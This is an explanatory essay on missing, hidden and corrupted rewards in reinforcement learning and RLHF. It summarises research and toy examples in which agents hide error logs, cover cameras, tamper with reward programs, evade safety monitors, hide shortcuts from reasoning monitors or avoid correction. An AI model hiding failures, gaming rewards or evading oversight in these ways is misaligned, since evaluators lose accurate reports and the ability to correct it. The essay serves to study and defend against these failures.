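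Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) give the example of developers who want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, but who train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't reliably measure honesty, predicting their results well won't show that the agent can design such an experiment. In place of tasks that nobody can grade, the researchers propose using tasks that experts can grade but non-experts cannot, and research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ended. Failure on these would be a strong warning, but success would be weaker evidence because the questions that experts also get wrong would still be missing.

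### The price of abstaining

According to AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory*, an AI system that declines to answer can avoid giving a harmful or misleading answer, but declining also removes its responses to difficult questions from training. An evaluator who declines to label hard cases faces the same trade-off.

Whether an uncertain label is better than none depends on the kind of error. Suppose 25 evaluators independently choose the better of two answers, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Their majority verdict will be right about 85 per cent of the time, so their labels are worth collecting. Now suppose the worse answer contains a persuasive mistake that reduces each evaluator's chance to 40 per cent. The majority will be right only about 15 per cent of the time, and adding evaluators will lower that figure further. In this case, it would be better to abstain. But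 evaluators may feel equally unsure in both situations, or even more confident in the second, so a rule of abstaining when in doubt can discard the useful labels and keep the harmful ones.

Abstaining from every hard case also reduces the probability of recording feedback on such cases to zero, whereas labelling a random sample of them would keep it positive. AISI asks whether a system could abstain on unsafe or low-confidence cases while the overseer still learns as much as possible and total regret stays within a limit. It also asks whether methods that help people supervise AI systems could abstain on unsafe questions and still limit regret. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this second question.

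Much depends on whether the system can still decline the same cases after training. If it can, and developers know how much is lost by declining, they can limit the loss without knowing what the right answer would have been worth. If it has to act, they face the same problem as in the example of the robot and the vase, where rewards that fit the record equally well call for different behaviour.

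## What happens when evaluators see only part of what the agent did?

Developers can count the cases an evaluator skips, but an evaluator who sees only part of a case may score it anyway and guess the rest. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback.

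When evaluators see only part of what the agent did but label every case, the recording probability is 1 throughout and positivity holds. With no labels missing, the worst-case bounds shrink to a single value, but that value may be wrong. The record holds the evaluator's estimate of the reward instead of the reward itself, which violates the assumption that the monitor is truthful.

### What the feedback rewards

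In the usual form of RLHF, people compare pairs of the agent's attempts at a task, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. The agent then learns to maximise the reward this model predicts.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when people see only part of each attempt. An attempt is a trajectory *s*, a sequence of states with a true return G(s). The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and has a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each trajectory s′ that might lie behind it. To the evaluator, the attempt is worth the average return under this belief:

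G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all s′.

The evaluator prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where *d* is attempt 1's G_obs minus attempt 2's, and a larger β means more consistent choices. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs, up to a constant. The agent then maximises J_obs, the expected value of G_obs, instead of the true expected return J. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

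The overestimation error of an attempt is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Averaging these over a policy's attempts gives E⁺ and E⁻. Lang and colleagues then define two faults, each relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J.

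Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. A doctoral student overjustifies, for example, by spending a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, so that the adviser is well informed but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J with one that is optimal for J but not for J_obs. Relative to the truly optimal policy, the other must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that, for every policy,

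E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J.

Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side rises. The left-hand side must rise too, which requires E⁺ to rise or E⁻ to fall. A rise in E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with a lower J is overjustification.

### The installation log

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also discard error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may therefore have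 stopped, for a return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a return of −5.

The table gives expected returns for two of the settings they tested. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure after seeing such a log.

| After installing the drivers | J, 50% chance of success | J_obs, 50% suspicion | J, 10% chance of success | J_obs, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
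| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the best policy is to try CUDA and log any errors. But a visible failure has a return of −4, while the evaluator values a drivers-only log at −2, halfway between the two returns it could reflect, 1 and −5, so hiding a failure looks better than logging it. The evaluator overestimates the return of each hidden failure by 3, and half of all attempts fail, so E⁺, the expected overestimation, rises from 0 to 1.5. Hiding errors is therefore deceptive inflation, and the agent would stop only if the evaluator, on seeing a drivers-only log, put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6.

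A more suspicious evaluator causes a different problem in the second setting. CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the evaluator would take the resulting log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent instead attempts the installation with errors logged, which shows that it isn't hiding a failure. E⁻ falls from 5.4 to 0, but the true return also falls, from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification. No level of suspicion can make stopping look best here, because an agent that hides errors either succeeds visibly or produces the same log as one that stopped.

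Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic. If the agent always hid its errors, for example, this evaluator would read every drivers-only log as a failure.

Their other example shows that overjustification covers more than its name suggests. The agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a numerical package. Installing NumPy successfully earns a reward of 5, and failing earns −1. By default a success produces no message. Detailed logging reveals it but lowers the reward by 1. Suppose installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that no message means success. The agent then skips NumPy and lets the evaluator assume it is installed. This is deceptive inflation, but it also meets the definition of overjustification, even though the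 agent has justified nothing, because the evaluator no longer slightly undervalues real successes.

Lang and colleagues tested these predictions with a simulated evaluator. The points at which the agent changed its behaviour matched the theory exactly for CUDA and in all but four cases for NumPy. This supports the mathematics, but it gives little evidence of how often real evaluators hold beliefs that lead them to reward an agent for hiding errors.

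### Working backwards from known beliefs

If a learner knows the evaluator's beliefs, it can search for a return function that, given those beliefs, explains the feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that a candidate fits all the comparisons if and only if it equals the true return function plus a constant and some function G′. This G′ must be the return of some reward function, and its average under the evaluator's beliefs must be zero for every possible observation. The set of all such G′ is the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, unlimited feedback identifies the true return function up to a constant, which does not affect the best policy.

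The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Every log except the silent one has a single explanation, so the learner can work out from those logs what stopping after Python is worth. An evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that silence means success values the silent log at 4.5 more than stopping after Python. The learner can divide 4.5 by 0.9 to recover the true value of 5.

In the CUDA example, some ambiguity about the rewards remains even if the learner models the evaluator's beliefs correctly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner can infer only their average reward from the feedback. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but the feedback also fits a reward of 20 for a success with messages off and 0 for one with messages on. An agent that optimised this second pair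 of rewards would hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues compared the two approaches in four settings, two for each example. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three, but in the first CUDA setting the agent still hid errors. Ambiguity remained in the second CUDA setting, and the researchers attributed the success there to luck.

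Modelling the evaluator's beliefs can even lead to worse choices. Suppose two options are worth 1 each and look identical to the evaluator, while a third is recognisable and worth 2. Standard RLHF correctly chooses the third. A learner that allows for the evaluator's uncertainty might assign values of 5 and −3 to the first two, which have the same average, and wrongly choose the first. It therefore needs some way to choose cautiously among the reward functions that fit the feedback.

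In practice, the learner's model of the evaluator will also be partly wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that, without ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return, with a constant of proportionality that depends on the beliefs. In the NumPy example, if the evaluator's true confidence is 90 per cent and the learner assumes 80, it infers a value of about 5.6 instead of 5 and still chooses the right policy. If the true confidence is 10 per cent and the learner assumes 20, it infers 2.5. Detailed logging, with a net value of 4 for a success, then looks better than the default, and the agent overjustifies as it would under standard RLHF.

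### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security vulnerability, because nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states. A trajectory's true return is the sum of its true feature strengths, each multiplied by the evaluator's weight for that feature. The evaluator's score is the same sum, calculated with the feature strengths the evaluator believes the trajectory has.

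Suppose valid code is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5. An evaluator who misses the vulnerability in a valid program gives it 2 instead of −3. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any program, the scores contain no information about its weight, and even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits them perfectly. But if the evaluator notices a vulnerability in one other valid program and scores it −3, a learner given the evaluator's beliefs about each program can infer the weight of −5 and correct the earlier score.

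More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the learner can write every trajectory's true feature list as a weighted sum of the believed lists. The evaluator may misread many cases, but must at least sometimes believe that each relevant fault is present. This condition is the counterpart of positivity for missing rewards. In theory, even a false alarm is enough, because the evaluator's feedback still shows how much they dislike the fault.

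The method learns the evaluator's values from the feedback, but it needs another source for the facts, including which faults the evaluator overlooked. Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a substitute for the evaluator's true belief model, provided the substitute can represent every combination of true return and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity. The second condition is harder for a more flexible substitute to meet, because added flexibility can increase ambiguity but never reduce it.

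They propose building the substitute from a large AI model's internal representations. The learner would first show the model only what the evaluator saw and fit weights on the model's internal features to predict the evaluator's scores. It would then apply the same weights while the model reads the full trajectory. In standard RLHF, by contrast, the reward model may read the full trajectory during fitting and so learn to reward events the evaluator never saw.

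That would be enough when information is hidden from the evaluator. If the evaluator sees everything but fails to understand it, the AI model must also reproduce the evaluator's blind spots. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They did not test the proposal, and they call this part speculative because a model that imitates a person in its answers may not do so in its internal representations.

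### People and language models

There is some evidence that real evaluators make such mistakes. According to Lang and Forré, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that language models can mislead people with limited time or expertise. The evaluators judged answers to questions and programming tasks, and overestimated how well the models had done. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists reward modelling with judges who see only part of the output as a research problem.

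Evaluators would still misjudge some interactions if they saw them in full. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes the partial observation that Lang and colleagues study from misprediction, in which people misjudge how an interaction will affect them later. For example, an evaluator with a complete log of a shopping assistant's advice cannot tell from it whether the customer will regret the purchase.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that earlier belief models need hand-specified beliefs, which do not carry over to open-ended language tasks. They train a second language model, the monitor, to read the agent's full trajectory and point out deception, instead of modelling the evaluator. A fixed verifier checks each claim. The monitor earns a positive score *c* for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting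 none, and −*c* for anything else. The agent's reward is reduced when the verifier confirms deception.

Li and colleagues prove that the agent is honest at every equilibrium of this game if three conditions hold. Some honest policy must be truly optimal, the penalty must outweigh what the agent gains from the evaluator's errors, and the verifier's average score must always be within c/2 of the correct one. A larger error could make a false claim score better than a correct report of no deception.

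They tested the method on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It beat the strongest alternative by 26.0 per cent at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. It also beat the best alternatives at succeeding without deception, by 15.3 per cent in tasks that involved searching for answers and by 39.8 per cent in online shopping tasks. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

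These results concern cases where a full record exists but the evaluator did not read it. For the CUDA agent, the monitor could see the command that discarded the error messages, even though the evaluator's log omitted that command. If that log were the only record, the monitor would have to guess too.

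## What changes when the agent can influence which rewards are recorded?

The test server in the earlier example loses results by a fixed rule. A learning agent can learn to change such a rule, because training favours whatever raises the recorded total, which may include keeping bad results out of the log.

### A correction that goes out of date

Suppose a household robot carries trays of glasses from the dishwasher to the cupboard. A slow trip always succeeds and is worth 1. A quick trip is worth 2 if the glasses arrive whole and −10 if the tray falls, which happens one time in ten. A quick trip is worth 0.8 on average, so the robot should go slowly. A camera scores every trip, but its wireless link loses one score in five, whatever the result.

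Of 100 quick trips, the log holds 72 successes and 8 falls. Weighting each score by 1/0.8 = 1.25 gives (72 × 2 − 8 × 10) × 1.25/100 = 0.8, the correct average. The robot then learns to cover the camera after a fall and hides 6 of the 8 falls that would have reached the log, which shrinks the log only from 80 scores to 74. The same weights now give (72 × 2 − 2 × 10) × 1.25/100 = 1.55, so quick trips look better than slow ones.

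If e₀(r) is the chance that the equipment alone would record a reward *r*, and h_π(r) is the chance that a robot with policy π hides it, the recording probability is

e_π(r) = e₀(r) × (1 − h_π(r)).

The second factor can change whenever training changes the policy, so weights estimated from last month's log may be wrong for this month's policy. Bridge functions don't use recording probabilities, so they can remain valid when the robot changes what it hides, but not if it also removes later evidence, for example by sweeping up broken glass.

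If the log showed the fallen tray and the covered camera, whether a score was missing would depend only on logged facts, so the scores would be missing at random. But if the robot covers the camera after every fall, no fall gets a score, and positivity fails.

### Hiding, falsifying and changing the rule

Covering the camera is one of several ways to avoid a recorded −10:

| What the robot does after a fall | What enters the record | Compatible with a truthful monitor |
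|---|---|---|
| Covers the camera | ⊥ | Yes |
| Shows the camera a photograph of whole glasses | +2 | No |
| Edits the scoring program so that falls earn 2 | +2 | No |

Only covering the camera produces a missing reward in the strict sense. With the photograph or the edited program, every trip gets a score, so the recording probability is 1, but some scores are false. The photograph gives a sound scoring rule the wrong input, while the edit changes the rule itself.

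If the designers' training software then counts ⊥ as 0, the software introduces the false number, and the monitor is still truthful.

### When hiding pays

The robot's true return includes unrecorded rewards, so hiding a fall cannot raise it. The robot has an incentive to hide falls when training maximises the recorded rewards instead.

Suppose the software scores a missing reward as *c*, and hiding costs the robot *k*. After an outcome worth *r*, the robot earns *r* if it leaves the camera alone and c − k if it covers it. It therefore gains by hiding exactly when

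r < c − k.

We assume for now that the wireless link works perfectly. With c = 0 and k = 0.2, the robot hides every fall and gains 9.8 each time. The recorded average for a quick trip becomes 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.78, compared with 1 for a slow trip. Being able to hide falls therefore makes the robot switch to quick trips, and it falls more often.

The designers could instead set *c* to the lowest possible reward, −10. No outcome is worth less than −10.2, so the robot never gains by hiding one. But if the link again loses one score in five, a robot that hides nothing earns an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on slow trips. If it can stay on its charging dock for a reliably recorded 0, it will stop carrying glasses, although each slow trip is truly worth 1. Slow trips earn more than staying on the dock only if the link loses fewer than one score in eleven.

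A less severe penalty can work if the camera is hard to cover. The robot never gains by hiding if *c* is no higher than the worst reward plus *k*. If a grille over the camera raises *k* to 8, then *c* = −2 is low enough. With the faulty link, slow trips then average 0.4 and quick ones 0.24, so the robot keeps working and goes slowly. This depends on *k* staying at 8, and a more capable robot may find an easier way past the grille.

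A reward model replaces the fixed *c* with an estimate. If its input shows the fallen tray and it has learned from earlier falls to predict −10, the agent gains nothing by hiding the fall. If its input shows only that the trip was quick, it predicts the average recorded reward for quick trips. That average rises towards 2 as falls disappear from the log, which further increases the agent's incentive to hide them.

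In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses a similar incentive in agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. In the simplest case, a violation increases the agent's expected reward if its gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10, a violation loses 4 on average if the monitor catches half of them, but gains 0.5 if it catches one in twenty. Baum argues that further training can therefore make an agent less safe by improving its ability to evade the monitor. Separate training in good behaviour may not help, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to follow the rules only during the good-behaviour training.

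Baum applies the argument to the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. An incentive analysis can explain why reward optimisation would favour such behaviour, but it cannot show that the model learned it this way. The model would also have to commit a rewarded violation during training before training could reinforce that behaviour.

### Treating silence as bad news

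Economists have studied when people reveal unfavourable evidence. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) show that buyers can get sellers to disclose information by being suspicious of those who stay silent.

Suppose goods have a quality of 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally common. Sellers can prove the quality for free or say nothing, but cannot lie, and buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, the price would be 1.5, so sellers with a 2 or a 3 would reveal their quality. The remaining goods would then be worth 0.5 on average, so sellers with a 1 would reveal theirs too. Buyers end up valuing any good whose seller stays silent at 0, the minimum, even though no rule requires them to.

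The argument requires buyers to know that the seller has evidence. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers investors who cannot tell whether a company's manager is withholding information or has none. These investors don't assume the worst when a manager says nothing, so managers with bad enough news stay quiet.

The robot with the faulty link is in a similar position. Suppose its owner knows that it hides every fall that the link would have transmitted. Of 100 quick trips, 28 then have no score, because the link lost 18 successes and 2 falls and the robot hid 8 falls. These trips are worth (18 × 2 − 10 × 10)/28 ≈ −2.3 on average. If the owner assigns −2.3 to each trip without a score, the robot still gains by hiding a fall that would have scored −10.

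Yet the owner's scores now lead to the right choice of trip. Quick trips earn an average of (72 × 2 − 64)/100 = 0.8, their true value, before any deduction for hiding. Silence after a slow trip is worth 1 because slow trips never fail, so the robot goes slowly. But the owner has to know which kind of trip preceded each silence, how often the link fails, how often trays fall and how often the robot hides them. An owner who already knew how often trays fall would have less need of a camera. Lang and colleagues' evaluator is also unrealistic because it needs exact knowledge of the agent's policy.

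### Corrupted reward channels

If the agent can also falsify rewards, the designers can no longer trust the rewards that are recorded. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) model this with a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into an observed one. In one of their examples, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward for as long as the robot stays in the shower. In the basic model, every state yields an observed reward, so none are missing.

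Their first result, a "no free lunch" theorem, is that no agent can do well without assumptions about the corruption. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any possible world then has a mirror world where the true reward is 1 − *r* wherever the first has *r*, and where corruption makes the observed rewards identical to those in the first. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both, and its total true rewards in the two add up to the number of steps. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

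Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since unlimited corruption removes any connection between observed and true rewards. Their next result is more discouraging, even though it assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful. Suppose an agent pursues the true reward and treats the observed one only as evidence. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its worst-case loss per step still approaches 0.99 out of a possible 1. This is because the agent, after exploring, settles on whichever state its beliefs favour, and in some other world with the same observations, that state is the corrupt one.

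Richer data can solve the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns what a state is worth only while it is in that state, so it can learn about the shower only by being there. With what the paper calls decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about one state from another, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen what standing in the shower is worth. A blank marks any state whose reward the agent can't observe from its current state.

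Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that can reach every state can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each reward from at least one place known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* places when at most *q* places are corrupt. With two corrupt places, observing each reward from five places is enough, because at least three of them, a majority, give the true reward.

The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent receives a report, not on what the report is about. This assumption fits a short-circuited sensor, but not an owner who cannot judge whether the boiler is free of limescale, because the owner would be wrong in every room. Hiding reports can also undermine the vote without adding any false ones. If the robot blanks one of the five viewpoints, two corrupt places can tie with the two remaining honest ones.

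If such data are not available, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* suggests quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the states with the highest observed rewards instead of going to the top one. Suppose there are 100 states, at most two are corrupt, and the top ten all have observed rewards of at least 0.9. An agent that picks one of the ten at random and stays there has at least an 80 per cent chance of being in an uncorrupted state. Its true reward averages at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it loses at most 0.28 per step instead of almost 0.99.

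Quantilisation requires good states to greatly outnumber corrupt ones. A single switch that disabled every sensor in the house could make most states corrupt. The agent must also be able to stay in the state it picks, which few real tasks allow. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies would not solve this problem, since many of them could lead to the same shower. The paper defines a general version that chooses among policies with different sources of reward, but calls it impractical because it needs too much data and computation.

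### Removing the reason to tamper

Another approach is to design an agent that gains nothing by tampering, however capable it becomes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input as separate problems. The paper assumes that the program computing the reward always returns a well-defined value, so its analysis covers hiding only when the software gives ⊥ a value.

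Their running example is a gridworld where the agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Two tiles let the agent switch the recorded value of each type of object between −1 and +1. The reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake, and visiting the user corrects it. A standard agent does best by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything.

Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent judges every imagined future by the reward function it has now. Editing the program so that broken glasses earn 2 tomorrow is then pointless, because today's function still counts them as −10. What happens when the user wants to change the function depends on how the agent plans:

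- **It foresees that an update will change its later choices.** The agent then has a reason to prevent updates, and in the gridworld it avoids the user.
- **It plans as if its present function will guide all its later choices.** The agent then has no reason either to prevent updates or to cause them.

The guarantee for the second kind of agent assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if people can read the function, since the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The guarantee also assumes that the value of a state under today's function doesn't depend on tomorrow's function. Even if both assumptions hold, the agent doesn't prepare for new instructions. A robot told to clear a cupboard might throw out china that its owner would ask it to polish the next day.

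This method doesn't stop the robot from covering the camera. If the current program gives a blank image 0 and a fall −10, the robot can gain by covering the lens, without changing the program. Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies for tampering with the input. One is a history-based reward function, which can depend on all the robot's past actions and observations, including the moment it covered the lens. They show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. But the function in their proof rewards only that policy, so a designer who could write it could program the robot directly.

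A belief-based reward function instead scores what the agent believes about the world. A robot that sees the tray fall and then covers the camera still believes the glasses are broken, so it still gets −10. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The agent must also plan as if its current model of the world will guide its later choices, or it may have a reason to interfere with updates to that model. Reading beliefs from a large neural network is hard, and a reward function that misreads them gives the agent a new way to score well without doing the task.

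The paper's causal diagrams can rule out an agent's incentive to tamper but cannot confirm one. The paper leaves it to later work to turn these principles into practical training algorithms and test them.

### Learning the goal while pursuing it

An agent that is still learning its reward function can influence what it learns by choosing which questions to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker if the parent recommends banking, and 1 for becoming a doctor if the parent recommends medicine.

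A process for learning a reward function is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent might learn is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable.

What the parents would say determines which properties hold:

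- **The parents always agree.** The process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.
- **Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other.** The process is unriggable, since neither parent is more likely to recommend banking. But it is influenceable, because the choice of parent settles the matter when they disagree.
- **The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor".** The process is riggable, and a child who knows this can pick the better-paid career by asking the mother.

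Armstrong and colleagues tested these situations in a small gridworld. In the case closest to missing rewards, the agent has learned that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asks, its reward is an equal mixture of the two reward functions. So it asks neither parent and walks to the money, for a nominal reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Its true reward is −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. The rule r < c − k explains this behaviour, because the default value of silence is higher than what the agent could earn after an honest answer.

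An agent can still manipulate an unriggable reward process. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The reward is still equally likely to depend on white or black winning, so the process remains unriggable, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing on purpose.

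They propose making the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. Suppose the designers tell an agent to follow whatever instructions an envelope will contain in an hour. The agent can write those instructions itself. If they instead tell it to follow the instructions the envelope would have contained had they never switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own. In the gridworld, the default policy was to ask the mother. The agent could predict that she would say "doctor", so it went straight to the stethoscope. This result illustrates the definition more than it tests it, because the experiment also treated the mother's answer as correct.

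The method requires a sound default policy and an agent that can predict what would have happened under it. It also makes the agent harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so designers have to settle a lot in advance. Everitt and colleagues (2021) point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. They also warn that even an agent with no reason to bias the answer may want more information, and might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

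### Evidence from language models

OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports that, during reinforcement learning, an internal model sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models. The examples include requests to exclude outputs from training or to give an attempt a negative reward. If developers automatically granted requests to exclude outputs, the model would be choosing which of its outputs affect training.

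A Google training run provides more direct evidence that a penalty can make misbehaviour harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

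The figure of 61 per cent measures how often certain terms appeared, so it overstates how far the model stopped discussing its shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell less steeply, from 88.8 to 63.6 per cent. Still, a developer who relied on those terms would have seen a large improvement while the solutions were probably getting worse. A correction calculated at the start of training would also have become too small. At first, the developer could have estimated the total number of shortcuts by multiplying the number openly discussed by 1.13, but by the end the right factor was 1.57.

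No training reward for the task itself went missing in this case, but the evidence that triggered the penalty did. A shortcut the model didn't mention therefore escaped the penalty, much as a hidden fall escapes its −10 when missing rewards count as zero. The model didn't necessarily plan this, since the penalty could simply have made the telltale words less likely. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which supports the penalty as the cause of the change. But the run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

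## How can training collect the rewards that are missing?

Every correction so far uses only rewards and traces already in the record. Designers can also go back and collect some of the missing rewards. If they randomly choose which ones to collect, they don't need to know why the others are missing.

### Random audits

The test server from the earlier example lost 50 outcomes for each option. Of these lost cases, 60 per cent of the fixes had worked but only 20 per cent of the rewrites, which the tester doesn't know. Suppose the tester picks 20 lost cases of each kind at random and reruns them. On average, 12 of the fixes and 4 of the rewrites will turn out to have worked. Each audited case represents 50/20 = 2.5 lost ones, so the estimated success rates are

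fix: (30 + 2.5 × 12)/100 = 0.6

rewrite: (40 + 2.5 × 4)/100 = 0.5

The tester doesn't need to model the server's crashes, because every lost case had the same 40 per cent chance of an audit, whatever its outcome. But the weight of 2.5 is essential, because simply adding the audited cases to the log would give the fix 42 successes in 70 cases and the rewrite 44 in 70, so the rewrite would still look better.

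Any single sample of audited cases may be unrepresentative. The standard error, the typical size of this chance error, is 4.3 percentage points for the fix, 3.5 for the rewrite and 5.5 for the difference. Since the true difference is 10 points, an audit of this size would rank the options wrongly about 2 per cent of the time and show a tie another 4 per cent. These figures cover only the error from auditing 20 lost cases instead of all 50. Even with a complete log of 100 attempts, an estimate of an option's long-run success rate would have a standard error of about 5 points. If the fix had 10,000 attempts and 5,000 lost outcomes, auditing 500 of those lost outcomes would reduce the error from auditing to about 1 point.

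Statisticians call this design double sampling. Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Double sampling for informatively missing data*, apply it to health records, where patients may leave their health plan before anyone records the result of an operation. They prove that following up some of these patients identifies the full distribution of outcomes if the outcomes that the follow-up doesn't obtain are missing at random and positivity holds for the follow-up. Both conditions are easier to ensure for an audit than for the original record, because the designers control the audit. But the first can still fail if the follow-up is a telephone survey and patients with poor results decline to answer. A review of medical charts avoids this problem because it doesn't need the patient's cooperation.

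An audit of the coding agent could fail in a similar way if evidence disappears. Suppose the agent deletes the files for 30 of the 40 lost rewrites that failed, and the tester replaces every unusable case with another. That leaves 10 successes and 10 failures as usable cases, so the estimate for the rewrite is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, above the fix's 0.6.

The tester should instead keep unusable cases in the sample and allow for each being a success or a failure. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) develops this combination of follow-up and worst-case bounds. Suppose the tester can judge only 16 of the 20 audited cases for each option and finds 10 successful fixes and 3 successful rewrites. Apart from sampling error, the fix's success rate then lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and the rewrite's between 0.475 and 0.575. These ranges are a fifth as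 wide as the bounds without an audit, but they still overlap slightly. Auditing more cases won't help if the task is beyond the evaluator's ability.

The agent also must not be able to predict or influence which attempts the tester will audit. If it knows which ones will be audited, it can be careful only on those, so the tester should draw the sample after the attempts are over.

Audits can also remove the incentive to hide bad results, but only if the audited rewards are weighted correctly. Suppose the robot that covers its camera after dropping a tray is trained with missing rewards counted as zero, and its owner now checks one in ten unscored trips by looking for broken glass in the bin. If training counts each drop found this way as −10, a hidden drop averages only −1, so the robot still benefits from hiding it. If training multiplies the audited reward by ten, each drop found counts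 as −100 and a hidden drop averages −10, so the robot gains nothing by covering the camera. This weighting makes training noisier, because a few audits have very large effects. The audits also work only if the robot can't empty the bin.

### Paying to see a reward

In active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses which rewards to observe, whereas in an audit the designers choose. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can see its reward at any step by accepting a fixed penalty. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including the rewards it doesn't see, minus the penalties. It decides whether to observe each reward before seeing it, so the unseen rewards are missing at random once the learner accounts for what the agent knew at the time.

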